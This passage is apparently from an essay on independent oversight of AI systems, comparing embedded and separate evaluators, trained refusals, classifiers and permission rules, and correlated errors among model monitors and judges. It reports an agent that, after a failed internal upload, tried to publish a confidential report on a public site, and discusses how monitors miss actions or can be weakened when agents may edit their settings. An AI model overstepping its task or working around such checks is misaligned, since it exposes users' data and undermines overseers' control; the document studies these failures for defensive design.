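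This is a good argument for embedding safety research, but it gives much less support to letting the same researchers approve a release. Someone who has spent six months on a model's refusal training knows a lot about how it could fail, but their reputation also depends on its success. Embedding can also make it harder to see when safety work is under-resourced, because the company no longer has a distinct safety team whose staff and computing power anyone can count. A developer that embeds its researchers could still keep a separate budget for them and a separate team for the final tests.

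### Hybrids

One compromise is to leave enforcers inside the project but have someone else pay and promote them. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with resident inspectors, who work at power plants but remain its employees. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would have a similar position at AI developers. Boeing's checkers also worked inside the company, but Boeing controlled their pay, and the 2024 panel still found that retaliation was possible. A developer that wants the benefits of embedding should probably take decisions about enforcers' salaries, appraisals and layoffs away from the product team before it changes any other reporting line.

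An outside employer can't prevent every kind of influence. Inspectors still make friends with the people they inspect, and the host can still be slow to answer questions. Rotating inspectors helps with the friendships, as Tirole expected. But Gujarat's old audit system already required rotation, and evidently it did little while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

Rotation also wastes knowledge, especially if testers move every year, because an AI tester might need months to understand how a company trains its models. Bringing builders into the safety team for a few years would give it current skills, but a tester who expects to return to the product team has a reason to please future colleagues, just as a risk manager who hopes for a trading job does. A developer could reduce that problem by making the tester wait before returning, or by sending her back to a different product.

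A third design separates advice from approval. An embedded specialist helps the builders make the product safer, and someone who had no part in that work decides whether it is good enough. Aircraft certification is formally divided this way, since the manufacturer must show that a design complies and the FAA must find that it does. When the FAA delegated its role, both jobs ended up inside Boeing. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its checking unit would not advocate for the company, which separated the roles again at the top of the unit.

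This seems the most promising arrangement for an AI developer, because the embedded adviser can know the model well without judging her own work. Its weak point is the communication between the adviser and the person who approves the release. If the product team can edit what the adviser reports, the approver may be as badly informed as the FAA was about MCAS. The adviser should therefore be required to report serious concerns directly to the approver, including those that colleagues believe they have answered. The approver will receive many false alarms and need enough staff to investigate them. The FAA let Boeing's managers filter its checkers' questions partly because it had too few staff.

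## Independence in software: checks inside and outside the model

An embedded adviser can object to a release, but no person can read every answer a model gives or approve every command it runs, so software has to enforce the rules on individual answers and commands. A developer can train a rule into the model, which then polices itself, or run a separate program that checks what the model receives, writes or does, and that the model can't alter.

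A trained refusal needs no extra computing power, and the model can draw on the whole conversation. But a model that polices itself is in much the same position as Wells Fargo's Community Bank. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI optimises Codex to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a required approval as an obstacle. The company therefore gives the approval decision to a separate agent with no other job.

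Outside checks can add a lot of protection. In tests described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a Claude model on its own blocked 14% of attempts to extract forbidden answers. Adding external classifiers raised that to more than 95%. The tests used only prompts meant to get past a model's training, so the 14% isn't Claude's refusal rate for ordinary forbidden requests.

Written instructions to a model are a check inside the model, like trained refusals, because they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program's permission rules determine what it can do.

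### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a demanding standard for outside checks since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that the operating systems of the day couldn't safely keep these users' files apart. The systems had more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code could read or change anything in memory. A flaw almost anywhere could expose secret files to a user who looked for it, and nobody could check that much code.

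Anderson proposed moving the check into a much smaller component, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with what the program's user may do, including whether the user may change the file or only read it. The component has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked: every attempt goes through it, including attempts by the operating system itself.
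- It is tamper-proof: neither a program nor a person can alter it.
- It is small enough to verify: analysis and tests can establish that it is correct, which for Anderson meant that someone could prove it.

These requirements roughly match the ways an enforcer can fail. If every attempt goes through the monitor, a program can't get around it by acting where it doesn't apply. If nothing can alter the monitor, the programs it polices can't capture it. If it is small enough to verify, an engineer can rule out ordinary errors.

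The reference monitor enforces decisions made elsewhere about who should have access to what. Anderson assigned those decisions to a separate authorisation mechanism, which records each user's clearances. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, similarly distinguishes the protection system, which specifies the policy, from the reference monitor, which enforces it. Many systems also divide enforcement between a component that judges each request and one that carries out the judgement. This division is useful for AI because a program that holds back every outgoing file until it receives approval can be simple enough to verify, even if the approval comes from a language model that is too complex to verify.

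*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, includes a principle called separation of privilege, which says that a lock should need two keys where feasible. If different people or programs hold the keys, one mistake or one dishonest holder isn't enough to open it. Two checks give this protection only if both have to approve an action. If either can approve it alone, adding the second check makes the system less secure.

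Their tutorial also called for simple mechanisms and a check on every access, both close to requirements of Anderson's. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that separation of privilege had become common in security practice, while simplicity and checking every access had not been widely adopted. Ordinary software was falling short of Anderson's standard well before language models made it harder to meet.

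### Shutdown systems in industry

Chemical plants and refineries have a physical version of the same arrangement. A process controller continuously adjusts valves to keep a reactor at the right temperature. A separate computer, the safety instrumented system, only acts if the temperature passes a limit, in which case it shuts the reactor down. ProcessOnline's *Integrating control and safety* explains that the international standard IEC 61511 calls for the controller to be "separate and independent" enough not to compromise the safety system.

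The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists five reasons to keep a shutdown system separate from the controller. The obvious one is to avoid common-cause failure, so that the fault that lets a reactor overheat doesn't also disable the shutdown. Engineers also change the controller far more often than the shutdown system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing it. Separation makes the shutdown system easier to validate and to protect from hackers, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems work properly.

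The practical reasons carry over well to AI. Developers replace their models every few months and have to retest the trained refusals each time, but a list of the sites an agent may send files to doesn't change when the model does.

Industrial plants don't always keep process control and safety systems fully apart, and engineers still debate how much separation they need, according to Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems*. In older plants, the controller and the shutdown system often came from different suppliers and shared nothing. In newer plants, the two may share a network, an engineer's workstation or even a processor. The 61508 Association doesn't rule out any of these designs, but it warns that a shared processor may require significant extra measures and that one team may end up building and maintaining both systems.

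Some AI classifiers are in this middle ground too. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which a small program called a probe screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes an answer. This adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed most of what the probe needs. But the probe depends on the component it polices, so a developer presumably has to train a new probe for each new model.

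### Sending a file outside the company

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an employee asked an AI agent to upload a confidential report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

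A trained refusal can draw on everything the agent has read, including the report and any confidentiality notice in it. But the same model that has just settled on publishing as the solution would have to refuse to do it. A trained refusal also meets none of Anderson's requirements, because nothing forces the model to consider the rule before each action, text it reads along the way can change its behaviour, and no one can inspect billions of weights and confirm that they contain a reliable rule about confidential files.

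A classifier has less information than the agent, partly by design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has opened, so the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier can't read the report, but it can compare the user's request for an internal upload with a command that would publish to an outside site. Anthropic has since added a check on whether shared code is going to a public, private or trusted destination.

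The agent can't rewrite this classifier, but the classifier is a full language model, far too large to verify. It also doesn't check many actions, including edits to files inside the project and commands the user has approved in advance.

A permission rule is much cruder. It typically lists the sites the agent may connect to and blocks the rest. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, for example, an exact site name on the list matches only that site. If the code-sharing site isn't listed, the rule stops the report, however good the agent's reasons. It would also stop a press release that the employee wanted to publish. But if the company keeps its private code on the same site, the site will be on the list and the rule will let the report through.

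Where a permission rule runs determines whether it is always invoked. Anthropic warns that a rule matching the text of a command can miss the same program when it is called differently, so the rule isn't a security boundary. It recommends a sandbox, which confines the agent's commands however they are worded.

| | Trained refusal | Classifier | Network rule in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | The whole conversation and any files the agent has read | The user's messages and the proposed command | The destination |
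| Always invoked? | No | Only for some actions | Yes, for commands inside the sandbox |
| Tamper-proof against the agent? | No | Yes, if the agent can't change its settings | Yes, if the agent can't change its settings |
| Small enough to verify? | No | No | The rule is, though the sandbox software is larger |

Claude Code combines all three. It checks its deny rules first, and no other rule can make an exception to them. A command that passes them may still need the classifier's approval, in which case both checks must allow it. But if the user has written a rule allowing that kind of command, that rule is usually enough to run it without the classifier. For that reason, auto mode, in which the classifier replaces the user's approval, does not apply the broadest of these allow rules.

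### Why a classifier can't be verified like a rule

Within a minute, anyone can read a network rule that lists three permitted sites and say what it will do for any destination. The program that checks destinations against the list is short, and an engineer could prove that it never lets any other site through.

A classifier is hard to prove correct partly because of its size and partly because a proof requires a definition of "correct". Anderson wanted a formal statement of what "secure" meant before anyone designed the system, but nobody has a formal definition of when a user has authorised an action. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which leaves it unclear whether the agent may overwrite the change's history. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the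 user had said for consent.

That leaves testing, which gives only probabilities. Anthropic tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n independent tests, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about

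3 / n

Showing that it misses fewer than one dangerous action in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 varied examples without a miss, and the result would apply only to actions like those tested. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to become "a source of deterministic guarantees".

An engineer can prove that a permission rule blocks unlisted sites, but not that blocking them keeps confidential reports inside the company, which is what the company wants. The rule enforces only a rough substitute for the policy. The classifier applies something closer to the policy itself, but less reliably.

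### Cost, false refusals and coverage

Safety classifiers used to require a lot of extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system in the background on real traffic, without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. It also needed only a fortieth of the computing of one of their earlier designs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1%. Much of the reduction came from running a light check on every exchange and a stronger one only on suspicious exchanges. At least for a narrow subject such as weapons, the added computing and refusals are no longer good reasons to rely on training alone.

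Checking an agent's actions is harder, because so much depends on what the user wanted. Both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in spring 2026.

| System | What the reviewing model checks | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Everything except read-only tools, edits inside the project and pre-approved commands | 0.4% | 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
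| Codex Auto-review | Actions that would leave the sandbox, 7.2% of the total in one sample | At most 0.9% of those reviewed | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping |

The table shows how little of an agent's work the reviewing model may examine, though not which product is safer, because the test cases differed. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could misbehave inside the sandbox without the reviewer receiving the action.

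Claude Code's two-stage check also trades more misses for fewer false alarms. The quick first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic had some reason to accept this, since people who are constantly interrupted tend to approve everything or switch the checks off.

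For most users, the alternative to a classifier is reviewing approval requests themselves, and they seem to be bad at it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and changed one approval request in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests.

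In one stress test, auto mode missed 81% of all the actions that went too far, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test gave Claude Code 128 versions of four routine tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 253 resulting actions, 160 reached the classifier. Another Claude model did much of the grading, and the scenarios were probably harder than everyday work. But the gap between this result and the 17% miss rate on cases Anthropic chose suggests that the rate depends heavily on who chooses the cases.

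### Who can change the settings

A separate program isn't independent if the people it restrains control its settings. Users readily loosen their own rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which allows it to do almost anything. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing approval for some shell commands, and Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. In that mode the agent can write to its own project settings folder without asking, so the check is no longer tamper-proof.

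An organisation can impose settings that its users can't override. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that a company's central settings override a developer's own, except in a few cases where a stricter personal setting still applies. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Command rules in the requirements can forbid an action or require approval for it, but can't allow one, and the strictest rule applies. A mistaken rule can therefore make Codex less useful, but it can't remove a restriction that another rule imposes.

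Users can still bypass central settings, and the settings can fail to load. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because on a computer that the company doesn't manage, users can bypass them without administrator rights. Settings that a company installs through device-management software are harder to alter. If Codex can't fetch its central requirements and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. By default, Claude Code also runs without its central settings on a machine that has never received them. A reactor shutdown system built this way would leave the reactor running whenever it lost contact with its sensors. Administrators can instead keep Claude Code from starting without its settings, but then a network failure can stop every developer in the company from using it.

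Someone has to be able to edit the central settings, and in Claude Code anyone with the Owner role can. The company can obtain a log of who changed what. If the Owner is the head of engineering, who has deadlines to meet, the company has stopped its engineers from changing the rules, but the person with the most reason to relax them still can. Customers also depend on Anthropic for the agent, the classifier and the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, and a Claude model that checks another may share its mistakes. A customer that wants a check independent of Anthropic has to supply its own, such as a firewall run by its security department.

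The same conflict arises inside an AI developer if the team that trains a model also sets its classifier's threshold. The principle of separation of privilege suggests a fairly easy remedy. Anyone on the team could tighten a rule, but loosening one or switching off a check would need approval from someone outside the team whose pay and promotion the team's managers don't control. Emergencies would probably require an override, since a faulty classifier can block thousands of harmless requests before a second person can approve a change. The override should expire within hours and send a record to internal audit, or the team will start using it for ordinary changes.

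## Independence of error: when two checks fail together

A developer that puts a classifier in front of a model's trained refusals has two checks, but the second adds protection only if it catches violations that the first misses. Even checks with separate code and managers can suffer a common-cause failure, in which both miss the same thing for the same reason. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

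### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose one check misses a share p of violations and another misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given violation with probability pq. In general,

joint miss rate = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where r is the correlation between the two checks' misses. This follows from the definition of correlation, which is the excess of joint misses over pq, divided by the standard deviations of the two checks' misses, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). When r is 0, a miss by one check gives no information about the other. When r is 1, which is possible only if p and q are equal, the checks miss exactly the same violations.

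If each check misses 5% of violations:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 makes joint misses about ten times as common as they would be if the checks were independent, and even 0.1 nearly triples them. At a correlation of 0.5, a developer might multiply the two miss rates and report that its checks together stop 99.75% of violations, when they stop 97.4%.

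### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately and deciding each result by a vote among the versions. The method, N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

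Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using programmers at two universities didn't prevent this. One of the Virginia programs failed 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all of those tests. Some of the shared faults were ordinary misconceptions. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision.

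The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students. They argued that the programming had been casual, that 200 tests were far too few, and that UCLA's own experiment had found almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, on top of the students' own testing, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected that the critics had counted identical faults, but a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input. Programs with quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had failed on the same inputs.

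The reply is convincing on the main point. UCLA apparently never tested whether errors were independent, and a later NASA-led study of 20 program versions, with one of the critics on its team, also rejected independence. The size of the effect is less certain, because Knight and Leveson used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They said the result might not extend to other programs.

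Extra versions still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 0.07% of tests on average, while groups of three failed on only 0.004%. Correlated checks can be much more reliable than one check, but much less reliable than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the question has become practical again because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program.

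### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have more in common than those students did. Developers train them with similar methods on much of the same public text, and sometimes on each other's outputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, where random choice would give 13%. Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither.

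Random choice is a lenient standard because one wrong option is often much more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. The study tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining excess agreement averaged roughly 0.14, so tempting wrong options explain only part of the overlap.

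*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found much higher correlations when models judged which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. On another 300 pairs, from a dataset about safety, their average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than using one of them at random.

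Adding more judges helps less and less. Hossain and colleagues convert n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, the figure for the main group of small models, provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 4.8. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the judges' vote, which can easily be lower than that of the best judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another.

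Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for accuracy, so this isn't just because good models agree on the right answers. If the trend continues, a developer's second check will be less independent of the first, while errors become harder for people to spot.

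### Judges that favour similar answers

Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another's work. If the judge would give the same wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company or with the same architecture as the judge.

Goel and colleagues measured this with nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 hard questions. The judges decided whether each answer was right without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and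 a more accurate Llama model 67%. The study is observational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how good it is.

Judges have more room for favouritism on questions of taste, where there is no wrong answer for them to share with the model they judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) make 9,312 choices between pairs of responses. They compared how different judges treated the same family's responses, so that a family wouldn't look favoured just because its responses were good. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges also found their own family's text more predictable. Adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of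 it, though the study can't prove that.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the strong preference models seemed to show for their own answers in earlier studies came from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure about it and may pick a wrong answer almost at random. When the researchers replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often favoured that one nearly as much. This uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the preference measured in four earlier studies, though about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

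A judge may approve a bad answer because it favours the author or because it can't solve the problem either. The bad answer gets through in both cases, but the cause affects the remedy. Hiding the author's identity might cure favouritism, but it won't help a judge that lacks the knowledge to solve the problem.

The way a developer presents an action to a monitor also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less likely to report a risky action when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling the model that it had written the action did not produce this effect. A developer that has to use the same model to act and to monitor can therefore reduce this bias, with little extra work, by starting the review in a new conversation.

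### A similar monitor or a weaker one

A monitor from the same family as the model it checks is usually capable and can follow the same programming languages, tools and tricks, but it may also share the model's blind spots. A monitor that is weaker or from a different family has different blind spots, but more of them.

Hossain and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, which were wrong about 34% of the time. Suppose an action goes ahead only if two monitors approve it, and each monitor's error rate is the same for dangerous and harmless actions. The joint miss formula then gives:

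| Monitors | Error rates | Correlation | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models from different companies | 8% and 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 11% |
| One leading model and one small model | 8% and 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 38% |

The small model errs more than four times as often, yet the pair that includes it approves fewer dangerous actions. That pair also blocks over three times as many harmless ones, which few users would tolerate. Its safety advantage would nearly vanish if the correlation between the leading models were 0.42, the average Hossain and colleagues found across a wider group of companies. The first pair would then approve 3.7% of dangerous actions. These judges were also comparing ordinary responses, not looking for violations.

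The small model is probably more useful for flagging actions than for blocking them. Its objection could send an action to a slower, more thorough check, so its many false alarms would use computing time instead of stopping work. Giving it an equal vote would be a mistake. Hossain and colleagues' mixed group of 11 large and small models had the most independent information, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

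Using a capable model from another family as the checker looks like the obvious compromise. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checks by a model from another family improved results more than checks by the same model or one from its own family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family.

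Later results are less encouraging. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model audit the evidence that other models had proposed on 300 factual claims. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't make the system's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the verdicts of a judge working alone. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three Gemini models were. The fact that a monitor comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that it will make different mistakes.

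A check that works differently from the component it polices is less likely to fail at the same time. A network rule that blocks every unlisted site can be wrong, but it can't misread what a user meant, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did. A reference monitor is also simple, so it has little in common with a language model. Knight and Leveson similarly noted that hardware designers look for ways components could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the components different.

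### Measuring the correlation first

A developer can't tell from ordinary operation how often two checks fail together, because a violation that both miss raises no alarm. If the developer builds a test set from violations its checks caught, the set will contain no joint misses. Test violations have to come from another source, such as people who write them deliberately or a thorough review of a random sample of real traffic.

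The developer then runs both checks on every case, without letting the first one's decision remove cases from the second. For example, on 400 known violations:

| | Second check catches it | Second check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First check catches it | 371 | 9 |
| First check misses it | 9 | 11 |

Each check misses 20 of the 400 violations, or 5%. If their errors were independent, we would expect both checks to miss one violation, or 0.25%. Both actually miss 11, or 2.75%, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. With so few joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.9%, but that whole range is far above 0.25%.

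Showing that two checks are independent takes more cases than showing that they aren't. If the 400 violations had produced no joint misses, the developer could be 95% confident only that the joint rate was below 0.75%, three times what independence predicts. The developer would need about 1,200 cases without a joint miss to lower that bound to 0.25%. For the extremely low failure rates that aircraft software requires, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment could establish that separately written programs fail independently.

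The answer key also needs checking. If a label is wrong, every competent judge will disagree with it, and the disagreement will look like a shared error. This matters especially for judges that are right 92% of the time, because a few bad labels could account for a large part of their apparent errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions, and the average correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under a different grading method. It stayed positive, but on such a small test its size depended heavily on how the answers were graded.

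Two checks might be nearly independent on most violations and still both fail on almost every request in a rare language. An average over all violations can hide this, so the developer should sort joint misses by type and read them. Khullar and colleagues report that monitors can look more reliable when tested on fixed examples than they are when judging actions they have just taken themselves, so the test should present actions the way the working system will.

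When a developer has too few known violations, it can at least compare how two models write. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of responses to ordinary questions and measured how many patterns they shared, after allowing for the mix of characters in each. The pairs of models whose writing differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, so this comparison can help a developer choose which pairs to test properly, but it can't replace the test.

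### People who miss the same things

The same formula applies to human reviewers, although nobody seems to have measured r for an AI developer's safety staff. Wells Fargo's auditors and its chief executive had separate reporting lines, yet both found the yearly dismissals reassuring. The FAA's review of the 787's batteries missed what Boeing's assessment had left out.

Shared training is one likely cause. People who learned to test models at the same few laboratories may have learned the same list of dangers, and they will all miss a danger that isn't on it. Experience doesn't necessarily help. In Knight and Leveson's study, the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson also suspected that testers tend to overlook the same cases as the programmers.

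Hiring can make a team more alike over time. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters prefer applicants whose skills resemble their own. A head of safety who came from model training may hire others with the same background, and each will be a good appointment individually. Hiring from other fields has a drawback, since a biologist who has never trained a model will overlook things that an engineer would spot. But the developer already has plenty of engineers, and the biologist is more likely than they are to notice that the weapons test contains the wrong questions.

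Reviewers who share an employer can also make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to what they know, such as facing the same launch date and hoping the model is ready. An outside evaluator is under less of that pressure, but it can still repeat the safety team's errors if it shares the team's beliefs about what models can do or starts from the team's report. If the report is wrong, the evaluator and the board committee that reads it may both approve the model for the same bad reason. At least one reviewer should therefore work from the raw test results and write down a conclusion before seeing anyone else's.

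A developer could test its reviewers much as it tests its classifiers. It could plant known faults in a model or its safety documents, give the same material to the internal team and the outside evaluator separately, and count the faults that neither reports. Reviewers would probably dislike this, and planted faults are never quite like real ones. The results would still be better evidence of independence than the fact that the two groups work for different companies.

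## What AI laws and company frameworks require

Banks and large online platforms must set up independent checks, while a developer can do so voluntarily. The rules for banks and platforms define an independent control function mostly by its reporting lines, and some also mention resources. The newer rules for AI developers borrow from both, but few require independence outright. None of these rules covers whether two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

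### The American bank standard

After the 2008 financial crisis, the OCC, which supervises America's national banks, began pressing the largest ones to strengthen their risk management. In 2014 it turned these expectations into formal guidelines, the "heightened standards", for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In the edition published by the OCC (2023), a risk management unit is independent if the bank meets four conditions:

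- The board or its risk committee approves the bank's framework for managing risk.
- The chief risk executive, who ranks one level below the chief executive, has unrestricted access to the board.
- The board or its risk committee approves that person's appointment, removal and pay.
- No executive from a front-line unit oversees the risk unit.

The definition of a front-line unit covers any unit that earns revenue, cuts costs, or provides operational support or technology.

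This is a strong definition of independence in authority, although the four conditions don't let the risk unit stop a product. Under the standards, the risk unit should also inform the board of any significant disagreement with the chief executive about risk, and of any significant failure by the chief executive to hold front-line units to the rules. Wells Fargo's Chief Risk Officer had the right to go to the board in 2012 and chose to wait, which would have been harder to justify under these standards.

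The standards are reasonably good on measurement, because the risk unit assesses the bank's overall risks itself and sets limits for the whole bank. They are weaker on resources. The OCC tells the risk unit to maintain the staff it needs, but a chief risk executive can't hire people the chief executive won't pay for, and the definition of independence doesn't mention a budget.

The standards took effect for the largest banks, including Wells Fargo, on 10 November 2014. Six months later, Wells Fargo's Risk Committee still heard the misleading figure of 230 dismissals, so a good definition evidently isn't enough to ensure an honest presentation.

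In the Federal Register (2025), the OCC proposed raising the threshold for the standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. It argues that the standards are too prescriptive for the rest, which could design arrangements that suit them better. The OCC also asked whether to refine the definitions of the three lines or rescind the standards altogether. It asked, too, whether to clarify that boards may rely on risk assessments written by front-line units, which would make it easier for a board to depend on the people it is supposed to question.

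The OCC's (2026) list of bulletins shows no final version of the proposal as of 2 December 2026, so the $50 billion threshold apparently still applies. Examiners may give the standards less attention anyway. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that a rule finalised in August directs examiners to focus on material financial risks.

In November the agency also gave its examiners a guide to banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The guide, OCC (2026), has a component on internal audit and independent challenge. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the guide doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks.

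### Article 41 of the Digital Services Act

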